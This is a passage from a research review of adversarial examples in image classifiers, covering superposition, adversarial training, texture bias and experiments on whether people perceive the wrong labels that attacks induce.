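In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, each with 20 internal units, to reproduce lists of 100 features. The design comes from Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Such a network stores only some of the features when all of them are present in every example, but it can store more when features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom appear together. The training data ranged from having every feature present to having about one in ten present. The rarer the features were, the more of them each network stored per dimension, and the easier the network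 was to attack.

The one exception was that vulnerability fell when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that each feature shared a line with only one other.

The experiment changed superposition indirectly, by changing the data, and rare features might affect robustness in other ways too. Gorton and Lewis think any such effect would work against their finding, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer routes through the network.

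The second experiment avoids some of this problem by training networks to be robust and then measuring their superposition. Networks trained adversarially on the same data stored fewer features per dimension. In the example shown, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number. The arrangement should matter even more for wrong labels, since it determines which class's score rises when a given feature changes.

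The third experiment used four ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, one normally and three with adversarial training of increasing strength. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so the researchers instead measured how accurately sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a layer's responses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those responses from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Its errors should be larger when more features overlap. With 8, 16 or 32 features allowed per reconstruction, the errors were smaller for the more robust networks.

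(The paper gives the widths of the four layers it studied as 256 to 2,048. Those belong to the larger ResNet-50, while ResNet-18's run from 64 to 512.)

The smaller errors may have a cause other than reduced superposition, though Gorton and Lewis see no other plausible one. Adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile patterns in the photographs. The remaining responses may be less varied, and so easier to rebuild, whether or not their directions overlap less. Even if superposition did fall, it could have fallen because the network stopped using those patterns. Robustness would then have reduced superposition, even though superposition had not made the original network vulnerable.

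To settle this, someone would have to change the superposition in an ImageNet network directly and see whether its robustness changed. Gorton and Lewis say that no method exists for doing this, and that they cannot estimate how much superposition contributes.

They also extend their theoretical argument to the networks trained only on wrong labels, suggesting that this training works because the noise is made of overlapping combinations of useful features. The seven arrows show how this might work. The noise that turns a tiger into a hyena contains more teapot than hyena, but averaged over all possible true classes, the noise aimed at "hyena" contains more hyena than anything else. A new network trained with random targets could therefore learn real hyena features from it.

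The superposition account fits the fixed-rule version less well. If every class takes the label of the next arrow clockwise, the pictures labelled "tiger" have more of the hyena feature added than the pictures labelled "hyena" do. This problem should mostly disappear in a space with many dimensions and small overlaps, because the target's own feature changes most. Still, the account needs more detail before it can predict results like those of Ilyas and colleagues.

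### Looking at the features under attack

If an attack works through many small overlaps, it should disturb many features at once. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features in ResNet-18 on 100,000 clean and 100,000 attacked images. In the last group of layers, an average of 126 features were active on clean images and 351 after PGD. After FGSM the average was almost unchanged, at 128, although FGSM did activate more features in the first layers (46, compared with 36 on clean images).

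FGSM is therefore a problem for the simplest version of the account. It may change the strengths of features that are already active, or it may have failed more often, since the counts include both successful and failed attacks. A comparison with random noise would also have helped, because any disturbance might activate extra features.

Stevinson and colleagues included random noise in a preliminary test of a vision transformer on ImageNet. Among photographs that the network originally labelled correctly, 98 percent kept the correct label after random noise was added, and none did after the attack. They then replaced the network's responses, one layer at a time, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The attack still worked almost every time at layers 2, 5 and 8, and on 89 percent of the images at layer 11. At least in the earlier layers, the autoencoder's features must therefore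 capture whatever changes the label. Stevinson and colleagues do not identify which features these are.

*Line of Sight* (2025) used PGD on a model that answers questions about pictures to make one class more likely than another in its answer to a fixed prompt. The researchers examined which features changed, hoping these would explain the new answer. The attacks usually changed hundreds of features, and those that changed most seemed random, with no obvious connection to the target class.

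The drawing with the teapot would lead one to expect this result, but one would also expect it if the noise exploited accidents of the network's weights, or if the autoencoder had found the wrong features. The noise often stopped working when the researchers changed the prompt, which perhaps fits the explanation based on accidents better. *Line of Sight* reports all this as a side result and urges others to follow it up.

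Linear probes test for features more directly, but researchers must choose the features in advance. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses one layer's responses to estimate whether one concept, such as "yellow", is present. Researchers can train a probe for every layer to follow a concept through the network during an attack.

Some early results come from fruit and vegetable classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder. When repeated small FGSM steps made a classifier label a lemon "tomato", the oval probe's output fell in the last layer and the sphere probe's output rose. In the first and middle layers, the sphere probe's output barely changed. When the attack changed the lemon's label to "banana", the yellow probe's output did not change at any layer, as one might expect, since both fruits are yellow.

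Here the features that changed do make sense for the new label, unlike the hundreds of random-looking ones in the other model. The two findings are compatible, because a network can hardly output "tomato" unless the activity in its last layer somewhat resembles its response to a tomato, however the attack produced that activity. One would look for small, unrelated changes adding up in the earlier layers, and probes for a handful of chosen concepts would miss them.

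The work was also at an early stage, with few examples. In a collection of fruit and vegetables, most spheres are items such as tomatoes and oranges, so a probe for "sphere" may partly detect those classes instead of the shape. Its output would then rise whenever the label moved towards "tomato", and the rise would not explain why the label changed.

### Whether this explains the hyena

Overlapping features could explain why several networks label a tiger "hyena", even though the label looks arbitrary. The noise would only have to make enough small changes to features that overlap with "hyena" in all the networks. It could do this without containing a visible trace of a hyena, or even much of a hidden hyena pattern.

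Overlapping features can explain a recurring wrong label only if the same overlap recurs in each network. In the invented task, layouts were similar across training runs only when the data constrained them strongly. A label that depended on an arbitrary overlap would change from one run to the next, as happened with independent features, where only 18 percent of attacks transferred. For "hyena" to recur, something in ImageNet's photographs would have to make the two classes overlap in every network. It might be striped coats, dry grass or a pattern that people cannot see. Superposition would then explain how a small change can exploit the overlap, but not why those two classes overlap.

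There seems to be no published test of this on ImageNet's animals. One could train several copies of a network, measure how much the direction for tiger overlaps with the direction for every other class, and use the overlaps to predict the wrong label for each attacked tiger. The predictions would have to be more accurate than always guessing the class the network ranked second before the attack. The closest attention should go to photographs where several copies gave the same distant label instead of the second-ranked one.

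## Networks whose wrong labels become visible in the image

In the attacks described so far, a person looking at the noise could not tell why a network labelled the tiger "hyena". But when an attack on an adversarially trained network is allowed to make large changes to a photograph, the photograph itself starts to look like the wrong class.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training photographs small. Adversarial training builds an attack into that search:

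min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε

The inner maximization is the attack. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels. Training repeats both steps for every batch. It can't find the exact maximum for a deep network, so a few steps of PGD usually approximate it. These steps make training several times slower.

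*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task with two classes to show how this changes the features a classifier relies on. Suppose the classes are tiger and hyena. One visible feature, say the coat, is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class in 95 percent of photographs. There are also 10,000 faint features. Each averages 0.03 for tigers and −0.03 for hyenas, but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so it indicates the right class only about 51 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and indicates the right class 99.9 percent of the time.

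An ordinary classifier therefore relies on the faint features and largely ignores the coat. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the average of the faint features for tigers from 0.03 to −0.03, which lowers the classifier's accuracy to 0.1 percent. The attacker cannot turn a coat value of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the coat keeps its 95 percent accuracy under attack. In this task, adversarial training produces that classifier.

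Tsipras and colleagues also prove that no classifier can have both advantages here. If the visible feature is right with probability p and a classifier makes errors on at most a share e of clean images, then

accuracy under attack ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on clean images can therefore be at most 19 percent accurate under attack.

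The robust classifier's label changes only if the coat changes, which a person would notice. Real photographs don't divide this neatly, but a simple linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s behaved similarly. After ordinary training, it gave some weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, but after adversarial training it used only the strongly predictive ones.

### Pictures that turn into another class

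Tsipras and colleagues then displayed the gradients of deep networks as pictures, only scaling and clipping the values. An ordinary network's gradient looked like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Since PGD moves the image along this gradient, its changes to the image should differ in the same way.

To make the changes visible, they ran untargeted PGD with much larger budgets than those used in training. For restricted ImageNet, the budget was 64/255, compared with about 1.3/255 in training. For CIFAR-10, it was 32/255, compared with 4/255. Images made with the adversarially trained networks took on prominent features of another class, and a person could often mistake them for members of that class. With ordinary networks, the same budgets produced images that looked like noisy copies of the original photographs.

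Size alone therefore can't explain the visible features. Tsipras and colleagues also blended each original gradually into its altered version, and the pictures in between looked plausible too.

These pictures are selected examples, however, with no count of how often the change is recognisable. None shows what a tiger turns into, because restricted ImageNet leaves out the wild cats. At large budgets, a photograph of a dog can also come to look like a bird, in which case "bird" is no longer a wrong label and the picture is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense. Adversarially trained networks still make many errors at budgets close to the one used in training, where the changes are much harder to see. Those errors may involve fainter forms of the same visible features, since the attack follows the same kind of gradient, but the large-budget pictures do not prove it.

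An adversarially trained network can use features that people can see and still separate two classes differently from how people do. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, cautioned that the idea that these networks see as people do still needed confirmation. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found evidence against the strong version of this idea. They used an image generator to make pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and each network matched people's choices only about half the time, no better than guessing.

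### What the robustness costs

Networks become less accurate on clean photographs when they stop using faint features. Tsipras and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, where their ordinary network labelled 92.2 percent of clean images correctly. The last two columns compare the networks under an attack with the budget listed in the first column.

| Budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Under attack, adversarially trained | Under attack, ordinary |
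|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.7 percent but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6 percent. With very few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits. As the training set grew, it began to reduce clean accuracy instead.

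Later work shows a similar drop in clean accuracy, although training with a small budget can leave it almost unchanged. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet100 had a clean accuracy of 79.0 percent after ordinary training, 79.3 percent with a training budget of 0.25 and 69.9 percent with a budget of 3. (These budgets seem to limit the total length of the change, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table.) Swin-L, a large vision transformer, was the best of the four networks that Reznik and colleagues tested on the full ImageNet list. It labelled 79.7 percent of clean photographs correctly and 62.3 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255.

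The loss of accuracy on the tiger suggests that some faint patterns help a network tell a tiger from other animals. This fits the relabelling experiments, in which networks learned the right classes from noise alone. A network that does not use those patterns is easier to interpret, but its wrong labels are only indirect evidence of which features an ordinary network uses.

### Visible changes without adversarial training

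Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, obtained perturbations that resemble the target class from a design that does not need adversarial training. The network receives several versions of the same photograph at different resolutions. As *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains, each version comes from shrinking the photograph to a lower resolution dₖ, adding random noise, enlarging it again and adding more noise:

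xₖ = upscale( downscale(x, dₖ) + noise ) + noise

The design also computes class scores at several layers instead of only the last one and combines them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine them with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to be harder to fool than averaging, the simplest method. They use several layers because an attack seldom misleads all of them. They report that when noise makes a classifier label a dog "car", the responses in its middle layers are still mostly dog-like.

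Standard attacks on a network with the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence produce recognisable shapes, but this does not guarantee that the network is robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the defence does not hold up against attacks adapted to it.

The use of low resolutions may explain much of the resemblance. A pattern that alternates between bright and dark from one pixel to the next mostly cancels out when the picture shrinks. An attack has to make coarse changes to influence every resolution at once, and people notice coarse changes. If an attack on this design added jaguar-like rosettes to a tiger, they might appear partly because the design lets little fine detail through.

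### Whether robust networks make closer mistakes

If adversarially trained networks rely more on visible features, one might expect their wrong labels to be closer to the true class. In the most direct comparison, *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. In the adversarially trained network, the attack changed one animal label to another fairly easily, but it almost never changed a vehicle label to an animal label. The division between the two groups was less marked in the ordinary network.

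They published these rates only as a shaded grid. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives figures that help put "almost zero" in context. Under PGD, its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled about 66 percent of vehicles and 43 percent of animals correctly. If the errors on vehicles were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each animal class would receive nearly 4 percent of the vehicle photographs, or about 22 percent for all six. A rate near zero is well below that, so the errors do favour other vehicles.

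Tian and colleagues found similar groupings in adversarially trained networks on all six of their image collections, including ImageNet. The networks often mistook cats and dogs for each other, and likewise the digits 6 and 8, but almost never mistook dogs for trucks. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) also reports that an adversarially trained network confuses vehicles with each other more than with animals. Neither study compares its results with those of an ordinary network.

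Bai and colleagues looked for the same grouping inside the networks. They removed the thresholds and other nonlinear parts, which leaves one fixed pattern of pixel weights per class, and measured the cosines between these patterns. In the adversarially trained networks, the vehicle patterns pointed in nearly the same direction and the animal patterns in nearly the opposite one. The ordinary networks showed no such clear division. Removing the nonlinear parts changes a network drastically, but the average internal responses to each class in the intact networks were grouped similarly.

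This still doesn't show that adversarial training makes the mistakes closer, because the same budget affects the two networks very differently. At 8/255, PGD pushes nearly every photograph well past the ordinary network's first boundary, but many photographs barely cross the adversarially trained network's first boundary or don't cross it at all. As with the seven attacks, a fairer comparison would stop at the first wrong label, or use a different budget for each network so that both are fooled equally often.

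Ordinary networks also differ from one another. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022), the wrong labels given by WRN-28-10, a standard design, were spread across the other classes, while those given by a network designed by an evolutionary search fell into clusters.

The results from Jeanneret and colleagues suggest the opposite. Their three standard networks, which classify 1,010 kinds of living things, were adversarially trained with different budgets. The height of a mistake is again the number of levels up to the nearest shared ancestor.

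| Training budget | Correct, clean | Correct, PGD | Mean height, clean | Mean height, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.4% | 12.3% | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 6/255 | 24.9% | 7.1% | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 8/255 | 19.7% | 4.3% | 3.76 | 3.71 |

Networks with stronger adversarial training made more distant mistakes, even on clean photographs. The averages under attack include photographs that the network had already mislabelled, which make up most of the errors. Subtracting them leaves an average height of roughly 3.2, 3.4 and 3.4 for the mistakes that the attack caused. These mistakes were therefore no more distant than those on clean photographs, and in the network with the largest budget they were somewhat closer.

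The increase probably has more to do with lost accuracy than with robustness. A network that gets four out of five clean photographs wrong has not learned the differences between species well, and its errors are likely to be scattered. Training the network on broad groups first and species later lowered the average at 8/255 to 3.49 and raised the accuracy under attack to 6.1 percent. Adversarially trained networks seem to confuse similar things when there are ten easily separated classes, but on a long list of similar species, adversarial training can weaken the network so much that this advantage disappears.

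Classes may also be close in these networks because their images have similar backgrounds. Tian and colleagues suspect that backgrounds make some classes easier to confuse, and they made the most vulnerable class more robust by changing the background. Vehicles and animals usually appear in different places, so a network that had learned only backgrounds would show part of the same division between them.

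### Stripes, skin and outlines

The coat is an obvious candidate for the feature that links a tiger to a jaguar or a hyena. The best-known evidence that networks use such textures comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images with the shape of one class and the texture of another.

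In the main example, a picture of a cat has the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4 percent and "black swan" 9.6 percent. That left about 0.1 percent for the other 997 labels, including every kind of cat. For a close-up of elephant skin alone, the network gave "Indian elephant" 81.4 percent. Across the tests, networks trained on ImageNet labeled images mostly by texture, whereas people went by shape.

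A network's preference for texture depends on its training images as well as its design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet with repainted surfaces, where texture no longer predicted the class, it learned to use shape instead.

Networks' reliance on texture is a plausible reason that adversarial noise makes them label tigers as other patterned animals, but the elephant-skin experiment does not establish it. In that experiment, the elephant skin visibly covers the whole cat at full contrast. By contrast, the dark and orange bands of a tiger's coat probably differ by a hundred or more brightness levels in the red channel, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 can reduce that difference by 16 at most, so the stripes remain. The noise might work by slightly shifting many internal units that respond to texture, but it might equally work through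 fine patterns unrelated to coats.

The labels fit the coat explanation only loosely, because jaguars and snow leopards have rosettes rather than stripes. A network that relied mainly on the coat should tend to label a tiger "zebra", and one that relied mainly on the outline should often choose "lion" or "cougar", which have a tiger's build and plain fur. The label "jaguar" could come from a mixture of the two, or from big cats appearing in similar photographs.

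*Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) comes closer to testing coat pattern under attack. It predicts properties of a pictured animal or object, such as "has stripes", and compares the predictions before and after an attack. On ordinary networks, the predicted properties for most attacked images ended up closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the true one. With adversarial training, they stayed close to those of the true class.

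That comparison favours the adversarially trained networks, because it includes only attacked images that they still labelled correctly. The reference properties also belong to whole classes, not to individual photographs. The predictor may therefore be detecting the class instead of the property, as the linear probe for "sphere" may have done when a lemon became a "tomato".

A cleaner test would be to give a tiger the plain coat of a lion, attack both versions with the same small budget and compare the wrong labels. If the coat matters to the attack, "jaguar" and "hyena" should become rarer for the repainted tiger and "lion" more common. But "lion" may already be the network's second choice before any noise is added, so the comparison would also need random noise of the same strength. Attacking an adversarially trained network with a large budget would make it visible whether the stripes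 break up into rosettes. As in the two-class example, though, that network might use the coat while the ordinary one relies on faint features.

Texture preference may also be less general than it looked in 2018. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) still treats shape preference as something to build into convolutional networks, which include ResNet-50. But Reznik and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators resembled people in their preference for shape and in their errors. It would be useful to test whether small perturbations also make those classifiers label tigers as jaguars and hyenas. If so, a preference for texture could hardly be the main reason for those labels.

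## Whether people can see the label the machine chose

An adversarial example seems strange because people assume that nobody would see the wrong class in it. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested this assumption. They ran eight online experiments. In seven, participants learned that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and had to guess those answers.

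### Bagels, baseballs and static

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for their first experiment and kept the answers of 185. Each person saw 48 images that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. Each image appeared above two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ninety-eight percent of participants scored above chance, and people preferred AlexNet's label for 45 of the 48 images.

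An evolutionary algorithm built these images from scratch rather than by adding noise to photographs. They are patterns of lines, blobs and colours that AlexNet labelled with high confidence. The "baseball" has crossing red lines that resemble a baseball's stitching, and the "bagel" is a round golden blob.

Someone might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" only because bagels are the right colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". This time 91 percent of people scored above chance, but the share of images on which people agreed with AlexNet fell to 71 percent.

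They also showed other participants all 48 labels at once. Of these participants, 88 percent chose AlexNet's label more often than expected by chance, and 79 percent of the images were given that label more often than expected by chance. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63 percent of the images, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The results barely changed when they asked a new group "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

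The other four experiments used different kinds of image:

- Eight squares of coloured static, which people had to match to labels such as "centipede" and "robin".
- Handwritten digits with up to 14 percent of their pixels changed. People had to say which other digit the machine had seen.
- Photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, covering about 2 percent of the pixels. This kind of attack can make a network label a daisy "jaguar", and its inventors had noticed that the patch sometimes looks like a tiny picture of the target class.
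- Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill".

None of the eight experiments used faint noise spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They argue that such images are less useful for studying how people recognise objects, because the eye may be unable to detect the noise or the screen unable to show it. The panda's noise is extremely faint, at less than one brightness step.

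### Counting people or counting answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to measuring agreement by counting the people who scored above chance. With 48 labels, someone who guesses should match AlexNet on an average of one image out of 48. Anyone who matched it on two therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, even though they disagreed on the other 46. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted.

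To show how little this requires, they worked out the result for participants wearing blindfolds. The probability of k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 48. About 37 percent of the blindfolded participants would match AlexNet once, and about 26 percent would match it at least twice. Adding half of the first group to the second gives 45 percent who "agree with the machine".

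Dujmović and his co-authors instead calculated the average share of images for which people gave the network's label. The table shows their averages next to the original figures.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
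| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 images for each label | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

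The difference is clearest for the digits, where most people beat chance but on average they picked the network's digit only 16 percent of the time. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half of the images. A slight preference for the network's label is enough to produce high figures in the third column. If everyone had a 60 percent chance of picking that label on each image, about nine in ten would score above chance over 48 images.

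Agreement also varied widely between images. One pattern that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. But when people chose from 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and the most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's for about three quarters of all 48. On average, AlexNet's label was the ninth or tenth most popular answer. It would have ranked about 24th if people's answers had nothing to do with AlexNet's, so people did see something relevant in many of the patterns. This usually helped them rule out some labels but wasn't enough to pick AlexNet's.

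### Harder alternatives and other images

Beating a random label is a weak test, because a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" doesn't have to look much like a volcano for people to prefer that label to "penguin". Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the evolved patterns and gave each one three alternatives that shared some visible feature with it, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8 percent with random alternatives to 28.5 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The network, choosing from all 1,000 labels, was more than 99 percent confident in its choice.

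However, this test may be too hard, because the researchers chose tempting alternatives by eye. In a later experiment, they asked 20 people what each image looked like and used the answers to help choose the alternatives. Participants then had to choose between the network's label and things people had already said they saw, so it isn't surprising that agreement fell slightly below chance.

The comparison with AlexNet's second choice avoids both extremes, because nobody picked that label for its effect on people. Agreement in that comparison was 61.6 percent. Dujmović and his co-authors reply that AlexNet was so confident in its first choice that its second may not be a serious competitor. People can probably often tell roughly what kind of thing the pattern resembles, and sometimes a little more.

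Agreement also depended heavily on the image. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five patterns for each class, and the researchers asked 100 people which looked most and least like the class. They then tested the best and worst patterns on new participants, with random labels as the alternatives. Agreement was well above chance for the best patterns and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. If people and the network had recognised penguins by the same features, any pattern the network confidently labelled a penguin should have looked at least somewhat like one to people.

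In one experiment, researchers started from images with random pixel values and applied repeated FGSM steps, which use the model's gradient, until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen class more than 99 percent probability. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time, next to five real photographs of a class, and asked which of the three contained that class. People did no better than chance overall, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single image. The noise filled the whole picture at full strength, so people are unlikely to have failed because they couldn't see it.

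That noise only had to fool one network, so it might have relied on accidents of that network's weights. The last experiment therefore used 20 evolved patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People again did better than chance when the alternative labels were random. When the alternatives were tempting, a randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen network gave the same label only about 10 percent of the time, whereas two networks agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Many networks can therefore give an image the same wrong label even when that label doesn't make sense to people.

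### A photograph shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested noise on real photographs. They merged some of ImageNet's categories into six familiar classes in pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they computed noise meant to change its label to the other class in its pair.

They made two changes to the usual attack so that it might work on people. The noise had to fool ten networks at once, which favours patterns that different networks share. Each network also had an added first layer that blurred the picture towards the edges, roughly as the human eye does. The noise was visible, changing pixel values by up to 32/255, but people with time to look still generally recognised the true class.

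The 38 participants saw each photograph for only 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. People make mistakes under these conditions even with clean photographs, so a slight influence from the noise could change some of their answers.

Any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it. This kept the noise just as strong, but it no longer matched the photograph. On two networks not used to make the noise, the upright noise succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of the time, while the upside-down noise changed fewer than 1.5 percent of their labels.

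People made more mistakes with upright noise than with upside-down noise. Elsayed and his co-authors published the averages only as a chart, but in a later analysis of the same data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright noise for 22 of the 35 people tested on cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 tested on spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 tested on the vegetables.

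The upright noise could have caused these extra mistakes by covering something important, such as a dog's muzzle, without looking like a cat. To test this possibility, the researchers also showed people, for example, an aeroplane with noise aimed at "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. Damage to the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either animal, yet people picked the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for the vegetables. It was statistically reliable only when people answered quickly.

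This is the study's best evidence that the noise carries some information about the wrong class that people can use. The result required a noise budget of 40/255, five times the 8/255 common in attacks on networks, and showing the images too briefly for people to look at them properly.

### As much time as they liked

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. (Elsayed was a coauthor, and the later analysis of his data comes from this paper.) People rarely misidentify a photograph they can study for as long as they like, so the researchers showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Both copies had the same visible content, so only the noise could guide the answer.

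They ran three versions, each with almost 400 participants. In the first, one copy had noise that raised networks' confidence in the true class, and the other had noise that lowered it. People's choices matched the networks' 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. In the second, one copy had noise aimed at a wrong class and the other had the same noise mirrored left to right, and the margin over chance was 5 to 7 points.

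The third version gave the same shift and is the hardest to explain away. The two copies of each image had noise aimed at different wrong classes, such as cat and truck. Some of the questions sounded absurd, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. But people tended to pick one copy when asked about cats and the other when asked about trucks. If they had preferred the sharper or less distorted copy, their choice would not have depended on the question.

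Even at a noise budget of 2/255, people chose the copy that matched the question 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that the researchers had not used to make the noise. Assuming that people guess whenever the noise doesn't determine their answer, it determined about 4 in every 100 answers. The same calculation gives about 71 for the network. Each participant compared 96 pairs, so if these were split equally among the four budgets, the 52 percent is based on more than 9,000 answers. A few hundred would have been too few to distinguish it from 50 percent.

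The effect was small, but it did not seem to come from a few outlying images. In the third version, the shifts in almost all conditions roughly followed a bell curve across images. Although the noise influenced people's comparisons, they made few mistakes about what the photograph showed in a separate test with single images, even at 16/255.

The noise had to fool six networks together and keep working when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk or shifted. The researchers added these conditions because participants would use different screens and sit at different distances from them. The conditions also rule out much of the fine detail that an ordinary attack can use, so a single FGSM step computed on one network would probably influence people less.

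The team also looked for what makes a network's noise more effective on people. They altered each photograph twice, once using convolutional networks and once using vision transformers, and asked people which copy looked more like the target class. People preferred the transformers' copies by 10 to 13 percentage points. The transformers' noise followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people's preference was weakly correlated with this difference (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The transformers also relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional networks. These results fit the idea that people notice noise when it alters outlines, though the two groups of networks differ in many ways besides their use of shape.

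The 2023 analysis also weakens the earlier result from brief displays. When 50 people classified the cat and dog photographs without a time limit, they were wrong 13.5 percent of the time with upright noise and 8.9 percent with upside-down noise. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may come from noise hiding parts of the animal.

### Recent studies

The effect on people can be larger than these small shifts, depending on which network is used to compute the changes to the image. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes computed on ordinary networks rarely changed people's answers, but equally small changes computed on adversarially trained networks often did, and could steer people towards a chosen class. The result for ordinary networks doesn't contradict the 52 percent, because comparing two copies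 of a photograph can reveal influences too weak to change what people call it.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images that lie on a network's boundary between two classes and records how people label them. The pairs that worked best included bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Variation in people's answers to an image was correlated with their response times. Because the images were built to be ambiguous, they reveal more about where people's own boundaries lie than about faint noise on a clear photograph.

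In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the reverse case, in which heavy noise makes the object unrecognisable to people but the network keeps the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still labelled every image correctly with nearly full confidence, while a second network labelled only 48.5 percent correctly. Borji uses the second network as a stand-in for people. This is questionable because noise tailored to one network often fails on another for reasons unrelated to human vision. His test on real people had only five participants. If larger tests confirm his result, a correct label would not guarantee that the network relies on anything a person can see.

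### A jaguar in the tiger

Zhou and Firestone's distinction between looking like something and being mistaken for it helps explain the tiger example. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to give a single label, which can't express the difference. A forced choice puts people under the same constraint, so their answers can reveal a resemblance too weak for them to mention otherwise.

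The experiments with noisy photographs suggest that noise that fools several networks can contain a faint signal of the wrong class, which people can detect slightly more often than chance. The experiments do not show that people can predict the label an untargeted attack will produce, because the researchers chose the wrong classes in advance. They also used broad classes such as "dog" and "bottle", and telling a jaguar from a leopard is a much finer distinction.

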